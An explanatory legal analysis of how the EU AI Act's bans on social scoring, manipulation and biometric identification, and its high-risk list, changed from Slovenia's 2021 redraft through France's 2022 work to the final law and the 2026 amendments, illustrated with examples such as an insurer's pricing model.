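The Commission's ban on social scoring barred public authorities from rating people's trustworthiness if the score led to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. One of Gross's examples was a benefits office that investigates people for housing fraud mainly because they used little water in certain months. He explained that the Commission had focused on public authorities because people often cannot avoid dealing with them.

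Slovenia extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, as the EDPB and EDPS had requested with social media and cloud providers in mind. According to Malgieri and Tiani, it also removed the reference to trustworthiness so that the ban could cover other kinds of rating. A letting agency that rejected tenants by scoring their unrelated social media posts might now violate the ban. A new sentence in recital 17 protects lawful evaluations for a specific purpose, so a bank could still score borrowers on their repayment history. The redraft is less clear about scores that combine repayment history with unrelated social media posts.

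The Commission's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covered only those due to age or disability. Slovenia added people's "social or economic situation". For both this ban and the one on subliminal manipulation, the Commission's text required that the system be used "in order to" distort someone's behaviour. Under Slovenia's redraft, it was enough that the system had this effect. Recital 16 still protected companies from liability for outside factors that they could not reasonably foresee and mitigate.

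A gambling app might, for instance, use spending data to find people in debt and send them offers on payday. The Commission's ban would not have applied, because it covered only vulnerabilities due to age or disability. Slovenia's version could apply, but only if the app was reasonably likely to cause physical or psychological harm, such as addiction. If customers only lost money, recital 16 left the matter to consumer law. This limit is odd because the ban now protected people on the basis of their economic situation, and the harm they are most exposed to is often financial.

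### Biometric definitions and the high-risk entry

Slovenia made smaller changes to the biometric definitions. Remote identification now meant comparing people with a "reference data repository" instead of a "reference database", perhaps to include less formal collections of images. Slovenia also added health and personal traits as examples in the definition of biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into groups by their physical or behavioural traits.

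The change to point 1 of Annex III was more important. The Commission had classified all remote biometric identification as high-risk, whether live or from recordings. Slovenia limited the entry to identification of people "without their agreement". An airport lane that recognises passengers who have signed up for it would therefore no longer be high-risk under this point. That is sensible if passengers can easily choose another lane, but less so if an employer asks staff to agree. The redraft did not define agreement. Because classification depends on the intended purpose, a provider might avoid the high-risk duties by writing in its instructions that customers must obtain people's agreement.

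The heading of point 1 changed from "Biometric identification and categorisation of natural persons" to "Biometric systems". This mattered because the Commission could add new high-risk uses only within the areas that the annex named. Emotion recognition fits the new heading better than the old one, but Slovenia did not add it as a high-risk use. Malgieri and Tiani criticised the text for leaving emotion recognition and biometric categorisation with little more than transparency duties. The EDPB and EDPS had wanted to ban most emotion recognition and any sorting of people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation.

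### Article 5 in the final law

The final law keeps Slovenia's extensions of the social-scoring and vulnerability bans but reverses most of what it added to the police exceptions.

| Subject | Slovenia, November 2021 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Others acting for the police | Under the ban, and able to use the exceptions | The same |
| Threats | Include critical infrastructure and health; need not be imminent | Imminent threats to life or physical safety, and terrorist threats that are present or foreseeable |
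| Crimes | 32 types, with a maximum sentence of at least three years | 16 types, with a maximum of at least four years |
| Urgent use | Police ask without undue delay and stop if refused | Police ask within 24 hours; if refused, they stop and delete the data and results |
| Social scoring | Public and private bodies | The same |
| Vulnerability | Age, disability, social or economic situation; physical or psychological harm | The same groups; any "significant harm" |
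| Annex III, point 1 | Identification without agreement | Remote identification, emotion recognition and categorisation by sensitive traits |

The Council's general approach of December 2022 still included Slovenia's police exceptions for critical infrastructure and health. In June 2023, the Parliament voted to ban live identification in public places altogether, and governments accepted narrower exceptions only in the negotiations that followed. *Recital 32* of the final law mentions the danger of biased results by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability.

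The final text also drops the word "convict" and refers to a person "suspected of having committed a criminal offence". But it lists carrying out a criminal penalty among the permitted reasons for a search, so the security firm could probably still look for the escaped murderer. The police would first have to assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although in an emergency they could register it later.

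Under the final recitals, "significant harm" can include serious financial loss, so the gambling app's customers are better protected than under Slovenia's text. The definition of remote identification now refers to identifying people "without their active involvement" and no longer mentions "agreement". The law also partly meets the data protection authorities' demands by banning most emotion recognition at work and in education, and biometric systems that infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation. It does not include the general ban they wanted on recognising people in public places.

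The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2025, companies that break them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties on high-risk systems, including those that identify people from recorded footage, but left the police exceptions unchanged. Those exceptions still apply only where national law authorises them, so police in other member states may not use live identification, even to find a missing child.

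## The high-risk list and the handover to France

Slovenia redrafted the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but left the requirements for those systems to France, which took over the presidency in January 2022.

### Two routes into the high-risk category

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Annex II of the 2021 texts lists EU product laws, including those on lifts, toys, machinery and medical devices. An independent body must check many of these products before they go on sale, a step known as third-party conformity assessment. Software that reads X-rays for signs of cancer may itself be such a product, while a program that detects people in a lift doorway is a safety component of the lift. A system can also be high-risk because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III.

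The Commission's Article 6 covered products and their safety components in one paragraph and Annex III in another. Slovenia gave each of the three cases its own paragraph. The Council of the EU described this in the compromise text as a clarification, but the new wording may have changed the rule. The Commission would have treated the doorway program as high-risk if the lift needed an outside assessment. Slovenia's text applied that test to "it", which seems to mean the program. A manufacturer could have argued that the law required outside checks on lifts but not on that component. The difference was probably due to loose drafting, because the presidency announced no such change. The general approach kept Slovenia's three paragraphs, but the final law returned to the Commission's test.

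### Additions to Annex III and deletions from it

The Commission's entry on critical infrastructure covered safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Slovenia added digital infrastructure, such as data centres and internet exchange points. It also added systems that control emissions and pollution, because their failure could cause irreversible damage to health and the environment. Neither addition was limited to safety components, so software that adjusts the burner of a small factory boiler to reduce its exhaust gases might have been high-risk.

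The other new entry covered AI systems used in insurance to set premiums, assess claims, and underwrite policies (decide whom to insure and on what terms). According to Recital 37, badly designed systems could lead to discrimination and shut people out of financial services.

Slovenia shortened the list for the police by removing crime analytics, tools that search large and often unrelated sets of data for hidden connections. Some of these tools would still be high-risk, because the list continued to cover profiling people during investigations. For example, a program that finds that two companies share a phone number would no longer be high-risk, but one that rates individuals as likely gang members would be.

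According to the Council of the EU's progress report to ministers of 22 November, the presidency had also narrowed the entry on deepfake detection. The change in the redraft is a few words that limit the entry to detection "for law enforcement purposes". Under this wording, a police press office could use an ordinary tool to check a suspicious video of its chief, but a detective checking video evidence would still need one that met the high-risk requirements.

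The presidency's summary of its main changes leaves out some smaller ones. The Commission had listed all software that allocates tasks to workers, and Slovenia limited this to allocation based on people's behaviour or personal traits. A warehouse program that hands out orders as they arrive would no longer count as high-risk, but one that gives the hardest jobs to the fastest workers would. Slovenia also added software that steers how students learn to the list, and extended the entries on police, migration and courts to cover anyone acting on the authorities' behalf.

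### An insurer's pricing model

A motor insurer might train a model on past claims and use it to set each driver's premium. The Commission's proposal did not list insurance, so the model would not have been high-risk, but under Slovenia's text it would have been. An insurer that built the model for its own use would then have had the duties of both provider and user.

The entry would probably also have covered long-established methods. For decades, insurers have set prices using regression formulas fitted to past claims, and Slovenia's definition of AI seems to include such formulas as "modelling".

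The neighbouring entry on credit scoring covered only assessments of individual people, and it exempted small providers that built a system for their own use. The insurance entry had neither limit. Read literally, it covered a small mutual insurer's model for pricing cargo ship insurance, even though nobody's access to an essential service was at risk. The case for including motor insurance is stronger, because drivers must have it by law and someone who cannot afford it may lose a job that depends on a car.

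### Keeping the lists up to date

Article 7 allowed the Commission to add uses to Annex III without a new law, provided they fell within the annex's eight areas and were at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission had to consider, for example, whether people could opt out and how easily someone could reverse the result. The progress report announced updates to these criteria, but the redraft appears to leave them unchanged.

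Slovenia instead tightened control over how the Commission used this power. The Commission had proposed to hold it indefinitely, but the redraft limited it to five years, with automatic renewal unless the Parliament or the Council objected. The redraft also required the Commission to assess every 24 months whether Annexes I and III needed changing and to report its findings to both institutions. This review was new for Annex I, the list of AI techniques. The Commission had already proposed a yearly assessment of Annex III, so Slovenia halved its frequency but added the duty to report.

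### The four issues Slovenia left open

In its progress report, the presidency listed four issues that needed more work, starting with the requirements for high-risk systems. Many delegations found these vague and wanted practical guidance, for instance on how transparent a system had to be to its users. They also found some requirements too strict. The Commission wanted the data used to train and test a system to be "free of errors and complete", which the presidency thought almost impossible in most cases. A motor insurer's records, for example, contain mistyped dates and undetected frauds, and omit accidents that drivers never reported. Yet breaking the data rules carried the same maximum fine as a banned practice, €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

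Several governments also questioned how the proposal divided duties along the supply chain. It placed most duties on the provider, although several companies often build a system together and it may be unclear where one company's role ends. The third issue was the burden on small firms, since many compliance costs are no lower for a smaller business.

The last issue was overlap with other EU laws, including the GDPR and product safety rules. Governments feared that companies would face conflicting obligations. For example, an insurer that wants to check whether its prices disadvantage an ethnic minority may need data on customers' ethnicity, but the GDPR generally prohibits using such data. The Commission had anticipated this conflict, and its proposal allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to correct bias, subject to safeguards. Governments wanted similar conflicts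 addressed in the rest of the law.

### From Ljubljana to Paris

Slovenia presented its redraft to the telecoms working party on 30 November 2021, and telecoms ministers reviewed progress on the AI Act three days later. Koritnik said that, "judging from the initial reactions", the work was going in the right direction (Council of the European Union, *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 3 December 2021*, 2021). Delegations had had only four days to react. He also listed the requirements for high-risk AI among the subjects the redraft covered, although it dealt almost entirely with the classification of such systems. At the same meeting, ministers agreed a general approach on a cybersecurity directive, a stage the AI Act reached a year later.

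France held a detailed discussion of Slovenia's text on 11 January 2022. Two days later it circulated a redraft of Articles 8 to 15, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems, and of Annex IV, which specifies the technical documentation. The Council of the EU wrote in that draft that France had resumed work where Slovenia "left off". France could move quickly partly because governments had already commented on the requirements in October.

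Most delegations sent comments on the rest of the law, Articles 30 to 85 and Annexes V to IX, at the end of January. France worked through these articles in a series of partial drafts. By mid-May it had completed the first compromise version of the whole law, according to its progress report for the Council of the EU.

### What France did with the open issues

France's January draft required data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible". An insurer, for example, would have to correct the mistakes it could reasonably find, but not guarantee perfect records. France also accepted that some requirements conflict. For instance, collecting less personal data protects privacy but can make it harder to check whether a model is fair. The draft let providers balance such aims. It also limited risk management to risks they could reasonably reduce through design or technical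 information. The final law contains all three changes.

The Commission's proposal required providers to estimate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of normal use. France also deleted this step, but the final law restored it. An insurer's staff might, for example, misuse a pricing model to decide which customers to investigate for fraud. Restoring the step was sensible because the model's developer can often foresee such misuse better than the people it affects.

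France added rules on cooperation between providers and users in the AI supply chain, and clarified when another company takes over a provider's duties. Its new obligations for general-purpose AI also addressed the supply chain.

France did more for small firms than Slovenia had. Small firms could submit equivalent documentation instead of everything listed in Annex IV if the authorities approved. Micro-enterprises no longer needed a formal quality management system, which France had identified as one of their main costs. France also reduced the fines for small firms and start-ups, and required the Commission to publish guidance on applying the law.

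The overlap with other laws was harder to resolve. France clarified how some duties related to those under the GDPR, but its May report still listed the subject as open. The report also noted that some governments feared the general terms of the high-risk list would include harmless systems. Some also wanted tighter limits than Slovenia's on the Commission's power to amend the annexes.

The police received more flexibility after France reworked the relevant rules and discussed them with justice and home affairs experts on 7 April. In urgent cases, they could use a high-risk system that had not gone through its conformity assessment and seek permission afterwards. A few delegations wanted a separate law or chapter for the police and similar authorities, but according to the report, the vast majority supported a single set of rules.

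### The list in the final law

Governments worried that the high-risk list would cover harmless systems, which led to a new exemption. The general approach excluded listed systems whose output played only a minor part in a decision. The final law exempts a system in Annex III if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that removes duplicate job applications could qualify. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and a provider that relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system.

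Most of Slovenia's changes to the list survived in some form, although the additions became narrower.

| Subject | Slovenia, November 2021 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Systems that control it, and its safety components | Safety components of critical digital infrastructure |
| Emissions and pollution | Added | Not on the list |
| Insurance | Premiums, underwriting and claims, for all insurance | Risk assessment and pricing of life and health insurance for individuals |
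| Crime analytics | Removed | Not on the list |
| Deepfake detection by police | Only for law enforcement purposes | Not on the list |
| Allocating tasks to workers | Only if based on behaviour or personal traits | The same |
| Education | Includes steering how people learn | Includes using assessment results to steer learning |
| Acting for police, migration authorities or courts | Included | Included |
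| Review of Annex III | Every 24 months | Every year |

The motor insurer's model is therefore not high-risk under the final law, but a similar model for health insurance is. A health insurer cannot use the exemption, because setting a price from someone's medical history involves profiling, and it must also assess the model's effect on fundamental rights before using it. This distinction between types of insurance is easy to apply, but it leaves out drivers who cannot afford compulsory motor insurance.

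The final law keeps Slovenia's five-year limit on the Commission's power to amend Annex III and allows the Commission to remove uses from the list. It reduces the maximum fine for breaking the data rules to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, except that small companies face the lower of the two amounts.

### The 2026 amendments

The rules for systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council approved the text on 29 June. The regulation was published on 24 July, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), and entered into force three days later.

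The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products and their safety components. A health insurer that starts using its pricing model before December 2027 does not have to meet them until it significantly changes the model's design.

The delay happened mainly because many national authorities were not ready and the technical standards were late. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the parts of the law they cover. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others. Governments had asked in 2021 how the law's vague requirements would fit with future standards, and five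 years later most of that question is still unanswered.

The amendments also changed some of the rules behind the other three issues:

- **Supply chain:** if another firm turns a company's system into a high-risk one, the company must share technical documentation, explain known failings and give access for testing. It has no such duty if it clearly ruled out that change.
- **Small firms:** all small and medium-sized firms can now use the simpler quality management rules previously reserved for micro-enterprises. Simplified documentation is also available to somewhat larger companies.
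- **Overlap:** AI in machinery moves largely to the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028. For other products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties it can limit because product law already gives the same protection.

The amendments also narrow the product route, because software that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. A program that groups lift passengers by floor to save time would normally not count, but the one that detects people in the doorway still does. The permission to use sensitive data to correct bias now extends to systems that are not high-risk, so the motor insurer can test its prices for ethnic bias if it meets strict conditions.

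The amendments also tighten the law. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including some that lack reasonable safeguards against such use.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that they mainly gave the EU more time. She thinks the law demands too much of high-risk systems. She is right that the core requirements are almost unchanged, including the one on data quality that France had already softened. Her description fits the machinery rules less well, because manufacturers of AI-equipped machines will now deal mainly with one law instead of two.
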